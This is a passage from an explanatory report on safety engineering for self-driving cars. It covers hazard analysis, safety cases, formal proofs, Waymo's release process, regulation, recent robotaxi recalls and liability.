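| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller cancels the change halfway, and the car straddles both lanes | Cancel only if the car can get fully back into its own lane |

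In the earlier calculation, the guard had to require a gap of more than 29.25 metres, including 3 metres for sensor error. The car behind can gain 5 metres a second, so a delay of half a second raises the minimum to 31.75 metres.

Omitting the car from the third lane is more serious, because the earlier model contained only the lorry and one car behind. A proof based on that model would still be mathematically correct even if the two cars collided. After the STPA, engineers can add the extra car to the model and run the proof again.

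Step 4 also covers causes outside the software. The sensors may not reach far enough sideways to detect the car in the third lane, or managers may have removed the check because it made the autonomous vehicle hesitate. Burton and McDermid find that published analyses of automated driving have so far focused on the technical system and its human operators, with little on how managers and regulators contribute to hazards.

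STPA does not give the probability of any of these events. The analyst also has to think of the examples in the middle column, so someone who has only driven on two-lane roads might leave out the car from the third lane.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers collect the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, mostly lists topics that a safety case must address. It calls for an independent assessment of the safety case but does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving.

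*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a newer approach developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assurance 2.0 adds defeaters, specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. Developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk.

A safety case might claim that the controller yields correctly when it turns left. To make this claim testable, engineers could restate it as "at most 1.5 collisions with oncoming vehicles in 10 million unprotected left turns", the limit from the earlier risk budget. The table shows a small safety case for this claim, with invented figures.

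| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. No turn ends in a collision while the assumptions hold | Formal proof | The model leaves out something that the real car does |
| B. Oncoming drivers break the assumptions in at most 9 turns per million | Recordings of traffic | Drivers in a new city accelerate harder |
| C. Perception errors exceed the assumed size in at most 5 turns per million | Recorded drives, compared with more accurate sensors | The recordings contain little low sun |
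| D. The planning software or the brakes break the assumptions in at most 1 turn per million | Software checks and tests on a rig | A software update changes the behaviour |
| E. At most 1 in 100 of these failures ends in a collision | Simulation | Simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones |

The failures in B, C and D add up to at most 15 per million turns. With claim E, the collision risk is at most 15 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per turn, which meets the limit.

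Splitting the claim reduces the driving needed to support it. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is within the limit, the fleet would need about 20 million turns without a collision, or 50 million miles at ten turns an hour and 25 mph. Claim B needs only about 330,000 recorded turns without a failure, and claim C about 600,000. Claim D needs about 3 million, but engineers can run many of those on a test rig. Road data can then check the argument after release, because a collision rate well above the limit would show that at least one supporting claim was false.

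However, the doubts add up, so engineers with 95% confidence in each of B, C, D and E can guarantee only 80% confidence in all four together. To guarantee 95% overall, they need almost 99% confidence in each, which takes about 50% more data.

Suppose a reviewer raises a defeater against E. A car that has not detected a motorcycle will not brake for it, so perhaps 1 in 10 perception failures ends in a collision. The total risk becomes 6 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit. To meet the limit again, engineers would have to cut perception failures from 5 per million turns to 0.5, and would need about 6 million recorded turns to show that they had done so.

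Assurance 2.0 sorts the steps of an argument into five kinds, and this small case uses all of them:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "yields correctly" becomes a collision rate.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here A to E.
- Calculation combines numbers, as in the sum above.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to data, such as the traffic recordings.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another, as when a proof about a model stands in for a claim about the car.

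Substitution needs particular care, because a modelling error like the one in the in-lane proof would defeat claim A. The doctoral thesis *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) presents ways to find such errors.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a claim, so engineers cannot easily tell whether they have covered every relevant concern. Their templates divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and prompt engineers to consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment in each phase. The prompt "environment" makes engineers more likely to think of low sun, but they still have to identify that hazard themselves.

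### How a proof fits into the argument

Formal proofs give a yes-or-no answer, but safety targets are usually rates. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) show how to connect the two in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, using collisions with pedestrians as an example.

Their targets, which build on Warg and colleagues' risk norm, are minimum average times between impacts. The target is 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h and rises to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. On urban roads at 50 km/h, they assume the car meets a pedestrian in the road once every 1,000 hours. To meet the 100,000-hour target, the car can hit the pedestrian at under 10 km/h in at most 1% of those encounters (1,000 ÷ 100,000).

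The proof itself ignores probability and shows that the car never hits a pedestrian as long as the models of its parts are accurate:

- The planner brakes as hard as possible whenever the situation is unsafe.
- The car's acceleration stays within a fixed margin of what the planner requested.
- Within their range, the sensors place the pedestrian to within a fixed error.
- Pedestrians move no faster than a set speed.

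Krook and colleagues then reintroduce probability. If the sensors, planner and actuators together depart from their models in at most 1% of encounters, at most 1% of encounters can end in an impact. Engineers can divide the 1% among the three parts however they like.

The same argument sets a much stricter requirement for serious impacts. An impact above 40 km/h can be allowed in only one in a million of these encounters (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). The proof does not limit the impact speed when a model is wrong, so engineers who relied on it alone would need the models to hold in all but one in a million encounters. They could instead prove separately that no impact exceeds 40 km/h even if the sensor error is several times larger, since errors of that size should be much rarer.

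A practical benefit is that engineers can test the sensing part on recorded drives and reuse the recordings after changing the planner. If they tested only the complete car, they might have to repeat the tests after each change. In the example, though, Krook and colleagues divided the 1% arbitrarily and offered no evidence for the assumed pedestrian speed. They also wrote that the approach still needed case studies of complex systems.

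### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides that its software is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria also form the main branches of Waymo's safety case. Six of them concern how the car drives:

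| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
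| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of success or violation on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |

The other six criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks on requirements, software bugs, the tracking of known risks, and monitoring after release. The progress criterion keeps the company from making the car look safe by letting it stop too often. The high-severity criterion includes a version of the Area 3 question, since a falling rate of new situations suggests that fewer remain to be found.

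Each method has an owner, who reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board can also limit the release by excluding conditions such as dense fog, introducing the software to part of the fleet first, or capping the number of miles. If the evidence shows only that a new version has at most 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of 2 million miles would keep the expected number at or below 0.2 until the company has more data.

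Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet add risks from such different sources into one total, so the board combines the twelve results by judgement. No criterion takes formal priority, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot check whether a release met them. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the methods, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all are internal to the company.

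According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how companies should show that they are ready. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that companies state both global criteria, which apply to the vehicle's overall risk, and criteria for particular scenarios. Waymo's predicted crash rate is a global measure and its scores in groups of conflict scenarios are scenario measures, but neither limits the risk of every individual decision.

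### Updating the risk while driving

A safety case usually describes average or worst-case conditions, but the risk on a given trip depends on the weather, the light and the speed. Live risk assessment re-evaluates part of the safety case during the drive, so the car can slow down or stop when the evidence for its safety gets weaker.

Krook and colleagues describe a simple version in which the car chooses its maximum speed to meet the same kind of targets. On an urban road with a 70 km/h limit, they assume one pedestrian encounter every 10,000 hours. If a car travelling at 60 km/h hits the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h in 5% of encounters, such an impact happens once every 200,000 hours, but the target is at most once every million hours. The car therefore has to drive slower than 60 km/h on that road, even when nobody is in sight.

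*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds live measurements to the hazard analysis of a self-parking car. The analysis starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes to conditions that sensors can measure, such as fog, rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network, which models how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with the quality of the training data and the detector. During the drive, it estimates how likely the detector is to be correct and how uncertain that estimate is.

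A small example shows why this can matter. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in clear air and 1 in 100 in dense fog. If the sensors suggest a 30% chance of dense fog, the estimated miss rate is:

0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.003

That is about 30 times the rate in clear air, so the car should slow down even though there is probably no fog. Engineers still have to decide how much it should slow down at each level of risk, and that rule needs its own evidence.

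Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation results to learn the limits of safe operation automatically. People need to review such limits, as their example shows. Under certain lighting, one learned rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain stays below a given level. The rules contradict each other, and driving faster is unlikely to make detection safer.

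A deeper difficulty, according to Burton and McDermid, is that the monitor has to recognise dangerous conditions the driving software has missed and decide on a suitable response. A light sensor can warn of low sun because engineers already know that glare is a problem, but no sensor would warn of the tanker that reflects an empty road unless someone had thought of reflections.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

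This process is useful because it makes people write down their assumptions. In the lane-change example, a few standard questions showed a gap in a model that a proof could not have revealed, and in the left turn, accounting for a single defeater quadrupled the estimated risk. A reviewer can also dispute claim C without understanding the rest of the software. Many safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

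The evidence that the process makes automated cars safer is mostly indirect. Waymo's low crash rates are consistent with its process working, but they may be due as much to its sensors, maps or choice of cities. Nobody has compared two similar fleets with and without a safety case. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made, and that confirmation bias remains a problem. A safety case written after the decisions would look much the same as one that had changed the design.

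Nolte and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, so some uncertainty about the open world will always remain. Burton and McDermid reach the same conclusion about unknown triggering conditions. In the Cruise crash, for example, analysts using STPA would have asked when pulling over after a collision is unsafe, but they would still have had to think of the case where a person is under the car.

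One response is to write requirements that cover a whole class of surprises. A rule that the car must stop and stay still after any unexplained contact would have covered the Cruise crash, even if no one had imagined that particular accident. The drawback is that the car would sometimes stop in live traffic after a harmless bump. Burton and McDermid argue that automated vehicles need resilience, the ability to absorb events that designers did not foresee, as well as protection against known hazards.

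As another response, Nolte and colleagues want companies to monitor their vehicles after release, reassess the risk whenever a design assumption turns out to be wrong, and ground the fleet in severe cases until they have fixed the problem. However, monitoring may not reveal a hazard in Area 3 until someone has been injured.

### What regulators require before release

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, but none of the main sets of rules requires a proven limit on the risk of each decision.

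The UN's 2026 rules come in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the global version requires a safety management system, simulation, track and road tests, a comprehensive safety case, and monitoring after release. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold.

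The first global rules for self-driving cars are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Regulation 185 will fail only if more than a fifth of the participating countries object by then, according to the United Nations notice.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), already in force, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must file its acceptance criteria, a description of its safety concept, its test methods and results, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. Together, these documents serve much of the purpose of a safety case.

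*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds the EU's terms consistent but notes that, because the rules take human driving as the baseline, they leave unclear how a manufacturer should deal with concerns that do not appear in net accident statistics, such as the shifts of risk that Koopman and Widen describe.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the approval procedure to later regulations. Burton and McDermid describe an earlier proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. Under it, a manufacturer would submit a safety case before release, and a separate regulator would then compare the accident rate on the road with a target.

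US federal law does not require approval before a vehicle is released. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which include no tests of driving decisions. A safety case appears only as a possible chapter in NHTSA's voluntary guidance.

| Rules | Safety case before release | Numerical risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Required once the regulation is in force | None |
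| EU 2022/1426 | Safety concept and supporting evidence required | Indicative death rate for a whole system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on later regulations | None in the Act |
| US federal law | Not required | None |

The EU comes closest to regulating individual decisions by setting a safety margin for turning across traffic, but that margin is not a probability. A manufacturer with evidence for a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per left turn could include the limit in its application under the UN or EU rules, but the authority would have no official figure for left turns to compare it with.

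## Decision faults found after release: recalls, permits and liability

American regulators usually learn of a bad driving decision after cars have made it in traffic, because there is no approval step before release. The faults found this way since 2025 are a rough measure of how much the methods used before release missed.

### How a fault becomes a recall

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. If the reports suggest a pattern, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for information. The company may then file a recall. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so the remedy is normally new software sent to the whole fleet. If the fault seems to continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

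A car that breaks a rule and hits nothing may never appear in the crash reports. Finding these violations depends on police officers, school-bus cameras and people with phones. News coverage prompted the school-bus inquiry that NHTSA opened on 17 October 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

States can act too. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits. Since 1 July 2026, police there have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. A company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

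### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive off to clear the road. The new predictions exposed a decision fault in which the software ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped".

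The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In one Austin case, though, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

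Violations continued after the update. Austin's school district reported one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, but another car passed a school bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of that incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. The November update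 could not have prevented this, because the car had no wrong ranking to correct. Its cameras showed the active signals, but it acted on the worker's wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the update was finished eight weeks after the first known event and almost a year has passed since. For example, with invented figures, 15 incidents in those eight weeks and 20 in the next 40 weeks of school would mean that the weekly rate fell by about three-quarters. NHTSA's actual total is not public, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School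 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

A count of encounters would be more useful. If the cars met 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the 3 ÷ n rule would put their violation rate at no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. A fleet that met 100 such buses a day could collect that evidence in about six weeks of term.

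### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its cars twice for driving into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the incidents in April and May. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to a perception fault (failing to recognise the construction zone), a decision fault (giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards), or both.

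Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

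The spring filing lists 13 entries in 38 days and the autumn count is 11 in 40 days, but these similar rates are weak evidence that the cars did not improve. The cars may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn, and "closed lane" may cover more than "construction zone". The entries also cluster, because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same set of cones. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates, so they amount to roughly three independent failures.

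On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November, and an incident with the California Highway Patrol the next day. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has no software remedy yet, so its cars are staying off freeways for now.

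The Highway Patrol incident was a different kind of mistake. Officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Waymo has not published a cause, but the most likely one is a missing rule, since a car can detect every patrol vehicle correctly and still treat them as slow traffic to overtake.

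### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to an account of the filing on AutoSpies, a car news site, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off into the path of a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction.

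A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), appears to describe the same event. It gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. Both cars needed towing, and nobody reported an injury.

The fault was in the software's memory of the scene. It acted as if the officer's order had lapsed once the officer was out of sight, much as Cruise's software had lost track of a pedestrian it had just been following. A temporal-logic rule could require the car to stay stopped until an officer waves it on, but the rule would need an exception because an officer may leave without signalling, and the car would then block the junction indefinitely. Engineers could have the car ask a remote worker after, say, 30 seconds, although that can go wrong, as it did in the January school-bus incident.

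Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The whole fleet has had it for only a month, and cars rarely meet an officer directing traffic, so the lack of reported repeats is little evidence so far that the update works.

### Avride's lane changes

Avride, which runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing service, had far more collisions for the size of its fleet. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 200 of its cars on 6 May 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Investigators watched videos of each crash and saw cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped vehicles, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. They wrote in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) that the driving "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

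The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that the car in that case, in Dallas, hit the door of a parked truck. Every car had a human operator in the driver's seat, yet only one crash report mentions an operator trying to intervene. *Avride autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that Avride declined to explain why the others had not. The company said it had made technical and operational changes after each incident.

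Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because their software could swerve or merge with little warning, leaving the operator too little time to react. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company traced the fault to constraints that varied with the scenario, under which the software could make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence". The software therefore chose the wrong move, and its perception or prediction may also have been wrong. A planner with an explicit risk limit might still have allowed these moves, because it relies on the same confidence.

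Avride says that three updates between January and March, fully installed by 27 April, resolved the problem by restricting sideways moves and blocking a lane change when the software identifies a conflict. These restrictions resemble the safety filters described earlier, but Avride added them after the crashes. The company also says its incidents per mile have steadily declined. But the recall covers only sideways moves, while NHTSA's list also includes cars that failed to brake for stopped vehicles. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, lists a further Avride crash with an SUV in Austin in May, after the updates, but the entry has no information on whether the Avride car was changing lanes.

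### What the earlier methods could have caught

| Case | Wrong decision | Harm | Where the fault lay | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Drove on while the bus was still signalling | None | Choice, after a change in prediction | Violations continued |
| School bus, January 2026 | The same | None | Wrong answer from a remote worker | Outside the scope of the first fix |
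| Closed freeway lanes | Entered the closure | None | Perception and choice | Failed |
| Traffic break | Tried to pass the police | None reported | Probably a missing rule | None yet |
| Officer's signal | Moved off without permission | Two damaged cars | Memory | Too early to tell |
| Avride | Moved into occupied lanes | Crashes with damage, one minor injury | Choice, perhaps also perception | Partly, by Avride's account |

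The school-bus fault seems the easiest to catch in advance. "Once stopped for a signalling bus, stay stopped until the signals end" is a short formula, and a ranked rulebook would have required someone to decide whether clearing the way could ever override it. Waymo's release review covers the rules of the road, but the August 2025 software still reached the fleet, probably because the feature and the new prediction method caused trouble only in combination. System-theoretic process analysis might also have helped. One of its standard questions is what happens if a command ends too soon, and for the command "stay stopped" the answers include both the bus and the hidden officer, though this is easy to see in hindsight.

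Another Waymo recall involved a similar decision fault. On faster roads, a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A checker that received the detection could have made the car stop.

The Phoenix closures are harder to handle because a proof about lane choice assumes that the software knows which lanes are open. A checker that uses the same map and detections would have approved the closed ramp. Engineers would need independent evidence, such as a check for cones in raw lidar points or a feed of planned roadworks. Waymo's June remedy included better advance warning of planned closures, but its cars still entered closed lanes in October.

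Apart from the one involving the officer's signal, Waymo's faults led to no crashes, so crash statistics could hardly have revealed them. Waymo's very low rate of serious crashes is compatible with all of these faults. Driving through a construction lane is usually harmless if the lane is empty, but dangerous if a worker is standing in it.

### Who pays after a crash

The manufacturer is entirely liable in law because the car has no driver. The Pennsylvania researchers gave a more complicated reason, that no method could bound the risk of a decision.

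Liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, explain that most crashes today are treated as negligence cases, so a court first considers whether the driver took reasonable care. As cars take over the driving, the question shifts to whether the vehicle and its software were reasonably designed, and product liability becomes central. Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from foreseeable use of a product with a defective design, manufacture or warning, even if the seller was careful.

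Liability does not always fall entirely on the carmaker. A human who runs into a robotaxi can still be liable for negligence. A software supplier may share the cost, depending on its contract with the carmaker and on whether courts treat driving software as a product or a service. Employers are also liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child on 12 January, the family could have had a separate claim against the remote worker's employer, based on the worker's answer.

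In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer. The Act applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. Once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, a company will also have to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

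### How insurers price the risk

Motor insurers set premiums mainly from how often similar vehicles lead to a claim and how much each claim costs. The Swiss Re comparison of injury claims, described earlier, takes the same approach, because it needed no knowledge of how Waymo's cars choose a gap.

An insurer could use a decision bound to cap its estimate of a fleet's claims. Suppose a fleet makes 100 million unprotected left turns a year under a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per turn. That allows at most 15 collisions a year, or $1.2 million in claims at an invented average of $80,000 each. If past claims show four collisions a year, the insurer will price near $320,000 plus a margin, and the bound adds little.

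The bound is more useful to a new company, which has no claims history. But the insurer would also have to price the chance that the assumptions behind the bound are wrong. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true rate is ten times the bound, it has to allow for 28.5 collisions, nearly twice the number that the bound permits. The price then depends more on how much the insurer trusts the assumptions than on the bound.

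Shared software also complicates insurance because it can give many vehicles the same fault. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with the same two faults. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, so an insurer's losses average out over many policies. Weil and colleagues warn more generally that when few developers supply many systems, one failure can affect all of them. They also expect manufacturers to be better able than individual drivers to insure themselves, in which case the companies would price much of this risk internally.

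### Whether a bound would change liability

A proven bound on decision risk would probably not move liability away from the manufacturer. Passengers in a driverless car make no driving decisions, so a better proof would not make them responsible.

The risk bound could still affect individual cases. In a negligence claim, a company could offer it as evidence of reasonable care, and the injured person's lawyer could reply that the company had knowingly accepted up to 15 collisions a year. In a product liability claim, the court would decide whether the design was defective, and it could find a defect even in a car that stays well within its bound. Koopman and Widen argue that avoidable patterns, such as rolling through stop signs, are hard to defend, and the bound would not change that.

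The assumptions behind the bound may matter more in court than its value. If a company had stated in advance that its left turns were safe as long as oncoming drivers accelerated at no more than 2 m/s² and perception missed no vehicle, investigators could check which condition had failed. Responsibility would fall on different parties depending on whether an oncoming driver had accelerated too hard or the system had missed a motorcycle. Knowing this would help a British insurer recover its money and help a carmaker and its software supplier divide the cost. Weil and colleagues suggest that premiums could depend on safety standards and certification, and a certified bound would fit such a scheme.

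A bound could have its most direct effect on permits. California banned Waymo from freeways although there had been no collision in the construction zones, and the company has to convince the DMV that its corrections work. A bound on how often its cars enter a closed lane, per closure encountered, would be relevant evidence. To support it, Waymo would have to measure how often its software fails to recognise a closure, and its return to freeways in June suggests that it had underestimated that rate.
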